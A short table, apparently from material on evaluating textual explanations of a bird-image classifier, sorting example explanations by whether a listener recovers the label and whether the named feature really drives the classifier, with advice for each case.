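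| | Listener recovers the predicted label | Listener does not recover it |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature strongly affects the classifier** | "A black bird with a red eye" for a bronzed cowbird, where recolouring the eye lowers the cowbird logit. The text identifies the class and names a real cause. Check that it is also true of the picture. | "Wetland habitat" for the jay labelled a little blue heron. The text may be a faithful report of a background shortcut. Keep it, and test the classifier on birds photographed elsewhere. |
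| **The feature hardly affects the classifier** | "A long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye" for a western grebe, where the classifier relies on the water. The text justifies the label but does not report the cause, and a lookup table could have produced it. Do not use it to predict the classifier's mistakes. | "Bird in motion" for the same jay. The text is generic and explains neither the class nor the decision. Improve the speaker before drawing conclusions about the classifier. |
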